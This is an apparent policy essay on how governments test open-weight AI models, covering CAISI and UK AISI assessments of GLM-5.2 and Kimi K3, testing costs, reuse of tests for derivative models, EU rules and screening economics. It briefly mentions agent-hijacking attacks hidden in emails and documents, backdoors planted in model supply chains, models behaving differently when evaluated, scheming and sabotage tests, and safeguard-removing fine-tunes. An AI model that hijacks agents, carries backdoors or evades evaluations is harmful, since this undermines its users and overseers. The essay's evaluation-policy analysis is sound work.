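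CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 public hijacking attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, it used one set of examples to find the most effective attack and another to measure that attack's success. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open models but worse than the closed US ones. This comparison would help a company decide whether to build an agent on a free model, and few small companies could produce it themselves.

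### Are the American evaluations fair?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached a political message to the 2025 evaluation, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected that the evaluation left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, used private benchmarks that nobody could reproduce, and looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias.

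One of the four US models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek was OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model, so Hartford is wrong to say that the comparison included no other open models. But one American open model is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek's weaknesses are typical of open models. Hartford is right that repeating Chinese government narratives isn't a security flaw. A buyer may want to know about it, but it belongs in a separate report from hacking ability.

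The complaint about private benchmarks is weaker, given how differently V4 Pro performed on tests that DeepSeek hadn't chosen. Outsiders can't easily check private tests, but CAISI at least chose the V4 Pro suite in advance.

CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it reported that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. Its summaries deserve more caution than its numbers. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied at 40% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%.

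The choice of models to test is a bigger problem. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. If it also published results from the same tests on American open-weight models, readers could tell whether a weakness comes from the developer or from open release. The American developers would also get a free outside test, which they don't get from the voluntary pre-release review because it exempts open models.

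### The limits of testing without cooperation

Most of these evaluations came too late to affect what people downloaded. Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot offered it through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That gave UK AISI and CAISI time to publish a first assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the strongest US models did so in an average of 20. But the hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes could not retrain the model without its weights. A government that wants a worst-case study before the weights are published therefore still needs the developer's help.

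Money is another limit. RAND's 37 model families came out over 16 months, or about 28 a year. The illustrative programme without a human trial costs $436,000 per family, so testing 28 families would cost about $12 million a year, more than the US centre's budget of $10 million. Adding a $1 million worst-case study for each family would raise the total to about $40 million.

Governments can pay for some tests as buyers of AI. NIST lists an agreement under which the US centre helps evaluate models for USAi, a service that federal agencies use to access AI. If the government published the results, private buyers could use them too. But these tests cover only models that agencies might buy, and they probably focus on what those agencies need.

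### Reusing earlier tests

Many open-weight models are modified versions of the same few originals. The sample in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) includes 90 models descended from one small Qwen model, 42 from a Gemma model and 39 from a SmolLM model. Running the $36,000 set of agent benchmarks on all 171 descendants would cost about $6.2 million. Running the full set only on the three originals, with a $500 check on each descendant, would cost about $194,000. Models this small would probably be exempt anyway, but larger models have descendants too. For example, the legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model on Kimi K3 (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*). A regulator would have little reason to repeat every hacking test on a model trained for legal work.

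How well a test of an original model applies to modified versions depends on the kind of test. Testing the original as released shows little about those versions, because even harmless further training can weaken a model's safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. A worst-case study, in which a skilled team tries to train the original to a dangerous level, applies better. If that team cannot do it with $1 million, a university with $50,000 is unlikely to do it by accident. One good study of this kind could therefore save hundreds of smaller developers from testing their own versions.

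A safety study of an open-weight model can't cover everything that other developers might do to it. Someone may merge the original with another model, use a better training method or spend more than the testers did. A regulator could accept the original study for a modified model only if the modification is of a listed kind, the training stayed within the study's budget and the modified model passes a short check for new dangerous abilities.

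A hidden fault in the original model is harder to deal with because every descendant may inherit it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. Casper and colleagues describe a similar risk in any long supply chain, where one participant can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If everyone relies on the same test of the original, a backdoor it misses affects them all. Independent laboratories should therefore examine the most widely used originals more than once.

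Developers can also compare a new model with a similar one that people can already download. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company did this before it released its Inkling models. Four organisations tested them:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people.
- FAR.AI tested hacking and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
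- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines also trained copies of Inkling that no longer refused harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling would probably add no material risk beyond existing open models. It considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make dangerous abilities easier to use, because two models with the same test score may not be equally useful to an attacker. Comparing a new model with older ones reduces the testing burden only if someone has already tested the older models well, and RAND's survey suggests that this is rare.

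An outside expert can also review a developer's tests without rerunning them. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. OpenAI reported adopting nine and explained why it rejected the others, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of these was to check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of errors in laboratory instructions. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests where results had stayed below the baseline, so the verdict on the model's danger seemed to depend on it. The reviewers could focus on the weakest evidence at a fraction of the cost of a second study. They still had to trust the company's data, so a regulator should also repeat a few tests itself.

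### Small firms under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice sometimes allows developers to reuse an earlier assessment. If a new model is similar to one that has gone through the full process and is no more capable on short benchmarks, its developer can skip some steps, including outside evaluation. This could help a company that releases a smaller version of its own model. It is less useful to a newcomer, which has no earlier model and may not know enough about other developers' models.

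Under the code, as under the AI Act, small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply. They and somewhat larger firms can ask the AI Office for support or resources to carry out evaluations, but the code doesn't guarantee that they will get any.

A developer's size is a poor guide to whether it needs help with the cost of safety tests. Under the EU's standard definition, a firm is small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either annual sales of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. An AI start-up with 200 staff, €10 million in sales and €2 billion in the bank would qualify. It could afford full tests, and its model could be as dangerous as one from a much larger company. A regulator could instead consider how much the developer spends on research. It could also simplify the forms and deadlines before removing any tests.

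### Accepting another country's results

A developer that sells or publishes a model in several countries may have to test it several times. If four countries each required the $436,000 programme, the total would be $1.7 million. Other industries have reduced this kind of duplication. The EU and the United States, for example, rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories. The closest published example for AI is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, in which the two institutes agreed on methods and released one set of results. But neither country has a compulsory test that the other could accept.

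Even one institute's results can vary. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's full assessment and 24% in the joint assessment published days later. The difference of 2.6 points is small for a test with 41 tasks, but if the maximum allowed score had been 23%, the model would have passed the first assessment and failed the second. Countries that accept each other's results need to agree on the model version, agent software, token budget and treatment of uncertainty.

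Countries could accept each other's test results without agreeing on the pass mark. Britain, for example, could accept an American score and still apply a stricter limit. That would save the cost of a second test without letting the more lenient country decide for both. Each country should also keep the right to retest a model when it has reason to doubt a result, since developers would otherwise look for the least demanding laboratory.

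### Screening before full tests

A cheap screen can reserve expensive tests for the models most likely to need them. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, of which five are dangerous. A screen costs $20,000 per model and a full test costs $1 million. If the screen catches a share c of the dangerous models and wrongly flags a share w of the safe ones, then

total cost = 100 × $20,000 + (5c + 95w) × $1 million

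One screen catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It sends an average of 4.75 dangerous and 9.5 safe models to the full test each year. A stricter screen catches 99% but wrongly flags 30%. If the full test makes no mistakes, the results are:

| Approach | Full tests a year | Total cost a year | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model in full | 100 | $100 million | None |
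| First screen | 14.25 | $16.3 million | One every 4 years |
| Stricter screen | 33.45 | $35.5 million | One every 20 years |

The stricter screen costs $19.2 million more each year and catches an additional 0.2 dangerous models, or $96 million for each additional one caught. Replacing the stricter screen with full tests for every model would cost about $1.3 billion for each further dangerous model caught.

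Whether the stricter screen is worth $96 million depends on what happens when a dangerous model is missed. A closed developer can still limit the damage, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open-weight models with hacking abilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The 2017 WannaCry attack cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million, so preventing one large attack could justify the stricter screen.

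A regulator could use the stricter screen only for open-weight models. If 40 of the 100 models were open, including two of the dangerous ones, the total cost would be $23.9 million a year. The screens would miss a dangerous open model about once every 50 years and a dangerous closed one about once every seven years.

These figures depend on error rates that nobody knows yet. With five dangerous models a year, it would take decades of ordinary use to distinguish a screen that catches 95% of them from one that catches 99%. Fully testing a few of the cleared models at random would hardly help, because so few of them would be dangerous. Researchers could learn more quickly by deliberately training dangerous models in a secure environment and testing the screen on them, though this might not show how it would handle a new kind of model. A single new training method could also cause the screen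 to miss several dangerous models in the same year.

The stricter screen also shifts costs onto developers of safe models. A safe model's chance of needing a $1 million test rises from 10% to 30%. A developer with a $5 million budget would then face a 30% chance of spending a fifth of it to test a safe model. Only about one in seven flagged models would be dangerous, so the regulator should not present a flag as a failure.

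Since the stricter screen protects the public, a small developer should not have to bear that risk alone. Large developers could pay into a fund for the full tests. The law would set their contributions so that they gain no say over the results. Each small developer would then pay only $20,000 for the screen. Even that is too much for a university with a $50,000 project, but the government could pay to screen all 100 models for $2 million a year.
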